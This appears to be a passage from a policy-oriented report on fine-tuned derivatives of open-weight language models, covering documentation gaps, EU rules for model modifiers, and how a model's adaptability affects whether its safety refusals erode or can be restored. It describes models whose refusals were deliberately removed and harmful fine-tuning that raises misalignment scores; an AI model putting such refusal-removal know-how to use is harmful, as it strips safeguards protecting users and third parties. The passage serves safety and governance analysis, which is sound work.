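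Descriptions of derivative models often leave out how the models were trained. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a search of Hugging Face for derivatives of four small models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen families. The search found about 2,700, which the researchers narrowed to about 1,300. They then checked how well each description covered the task, method, training data and safety. The derivatives they tested ranged from coding assistants to models whose makers had deliberately removed refusals. A company that finds such a model must decide whether to use it, reject it or try to repair it, often without knowing exactly how its maker trained it.

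Even so, the bank needs much less than full tamper resistance. It controls its own training, so it can add safety examples, apply a method like SafeLoRA and test the result. It would also benefit from a base model trained with a method like CRL, which helps a model keep its refusals through harmless fine-tuning. Such customers could reward laboratories for protection against accidents, but they have little reason to pay for protection against attackers.

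The law could give modifiers a stronger reason to care. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties for its modification if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Few developers come close to that threshold. For Llama-3-8B, it would be about 5 trillion tokens of further training, more than 20 times as many as were used in the mid-training that made Llama-3.2-3B responsive to reinforcement learning.

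The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, although those rules do not yet apply. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, will have the duties of a provider however little computation it uses. It would then have good reason to choose a base model whose behaviour survives fine-tuning and to record its changes. Hobbyists who publish adapters face much weaker pressure. Many already replace the licences of the models they modify, so licence conditions are unlikely to constrain them as a legal duty would.

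### A responsive model also learns safety faster

Adaptability can also make a model safer, because laboratories have to train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that learns slowly will also be slow to learn this. In the weight-decay experiments, Han and colleagues found that the more adaptable models also did better after training on how to answer harmful requests safely.

The same responsiveness can help someone repair a damaged model. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a model that describes pictures, after harmful fine-tuning, responded to one picture with an invented scene and received a misalignment score of 95 out of 100. Further training on harmless data reduced the score to 55, though the new answer was still judgmental and relied on stereotypes. One example cannot show how often such repairs work. Qwen3-4B's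 share of harmful answers fell from 27 to 8.5 per cent after ordinary arithmetic training, which suggests that a model with weak safety training can become safer even when the new training isn't meant to improve its safety.

Whether adaptability helps or harms a model's values therefore depends largely on who trains it last. The company that runs a closed model does the final training itself, whereas an open-weight model's safety training has to withstand any further training by other people. A careful developer has a better chance of adding a skill to an adaptable model and restoring any refusals this weakened. A hostile developer gains less from adaptability, because current models lose their refusals so easily that even one that is hard to adapt offers little protection.
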